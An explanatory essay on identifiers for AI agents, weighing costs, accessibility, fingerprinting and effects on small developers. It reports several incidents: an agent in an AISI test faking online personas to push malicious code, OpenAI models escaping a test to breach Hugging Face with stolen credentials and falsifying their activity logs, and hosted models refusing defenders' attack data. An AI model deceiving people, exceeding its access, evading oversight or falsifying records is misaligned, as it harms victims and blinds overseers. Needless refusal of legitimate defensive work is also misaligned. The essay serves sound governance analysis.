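
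Web encryption is a possible precedent for agent identifiers. No central authority forced websites to adopt HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, but browsers warned visitors about sites without it, and it gradually became normal. Future personal assistants might similarly warn their users about unidentified agents.

Chan and colleagues want agents without IDs to keep some access, partly because nobody yet knows the wider effects of IDs. Someone who runs an agent at home has no deployer to issue an ID. A strict ID requirement could lock that person out or force them to use a large company's agent instead.

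This is a sensible compromise for ordinary websites, where a bad agent can do little harm. It is less convincing for transfers of €100,000, where even one payment a day may be too many. A bank could refuse large payments from unidentified agents and still let them check a balance.

### Who pays for the checks

The costs and benefits of checking agents' IDs fall on different businesses. A bank that has to refund victims of fraud may save money by checking. A small online shop would have to pay for the checking software and might lose sales, because an agent turned away by one shop can buy from another. Shops will probably wait until a payment company or the law makes all of them check.

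If a service limits everyone who can't show an agent's ID or prove that they are human, some people who don't use agents will fail the test and be limited too. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out software, to decide who needs an ID. Blind users already have trouble with many of these puzzles, and a site that used them this way would treat a blind user who answered wrongly as an unregistered machine.

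### Agents that pass as people

An ID rule for agents works only if a service can recognize an agent when it is dealing with one. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents in the 2025 index had published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues regarded CAPTCHAs as an interim measure because software was getting better at solving them. Researchers are instead trying to recognise agents by the traces they leave. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system that combines several kinds of trace to identify web agents, and *FP-Agent* (2026) applies fingerprinting to agents that use a browser. Such methods could identify agents whose makers haven't tried to disguise them, but an operator who knows which traces reveal an agent can try to change them.

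Some agents have posed as people without being told to. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and careful review of the code was enough to keep it out without anyone having to establish who or what had submitted it.

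If passing as a person is easier than getting an ID, a rule requiring IDs will mostly burden honest operators. For important actions, a bank could require either an agent's ID or fresh proof that a person is present, such as approval on a registered phone. This would stop an agent that has only the owner's password, but not one that also controls the phone. It would also slow down customers who act for themselves.

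An agent that identifies itself honestly can also act for a hidden one. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult who shows a genuine ID to buy alcohol for a minor.

### What happens to small developers

Large companies can spread the cost of an ID over more agents. Suppose every version of an agent needs an audit that costs €20,000. The purchasing agent's developer would pay 20 cents for each of its 100,000 copies. A developer with 200 copies would pay €100 for each, and would pay again after the next major update.

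Small developers would also depend on whoever decides which IDs are accepted. If a big platform accepts only IDs from a few approved issuers, and also sells its own agent, it has an obvious reason to delay approving a rival's agent. Competition authorities would have to watch for such delays, or the law could require platforms to accept IDs from any issuer that met a public standard.

Chan and colleagues suggest an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates free and automatic, so that agent software could request an ID for its user. That would solve most of the cost problem, but a free automatic ID may contain very little information. Let's Encrypt confirms that someone controls a web address but doesn't check who they are. If agent IDs were issued on those terms, a bank could recognise the same agent next time but wouldn't know whom to call when the agent pays a forged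 invoice. The bank would only know that if someone had paid for an identity check.

Free IDs might therefore be enough for agents that browse or make small purchases, with an identity check only for those that move larger sums. A hobbyist could then experiment without paperwork, and a start-up would pay for the check only when its customers began to trust it with larger sums.

### Would an identifier have helped Hugging Face?

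Access conditions would have done little against the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. By then the company had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible or whether it was hosted or open-weight.

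OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had breached Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't known until a week after the breach. Its security staff had noticed unusual activity but connected it to the breach only when they contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

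With a reliable identifier on the agents' requests, Hugging Face could have known on the first day whom to call, and would have known whether anyone could switch the model off. But the requests probably wouldn't have included one. The test wasn't supposed to give the models direct internet access, so OpenAI had no reason to issue them IDs for outside services. OpenAI (2026) also states that the models used stolen credentials and got into four accounts on other services, one of which relayed their outgoing traffic. A service that checked those accounts would have found genuine ones belonging to somebody else.

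Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams spoke, so it didn't need a name to protect itself. Its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours. They had to run an open-weight model on their own machines because the hosted models they tried first refused to process the attack data. A rule that treated every self-run model as suspect could have made this work harder.

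The longest delay was inside OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An identifier that Hugging Face could read would not have shortened this delay. An internal record linking every outgoing connection to a particular test might have, if someone had been responsible for explaining connections that matched no approved test. OpenAI could not have let the agents keep that record themselves, because some had falsified their own activity logs.
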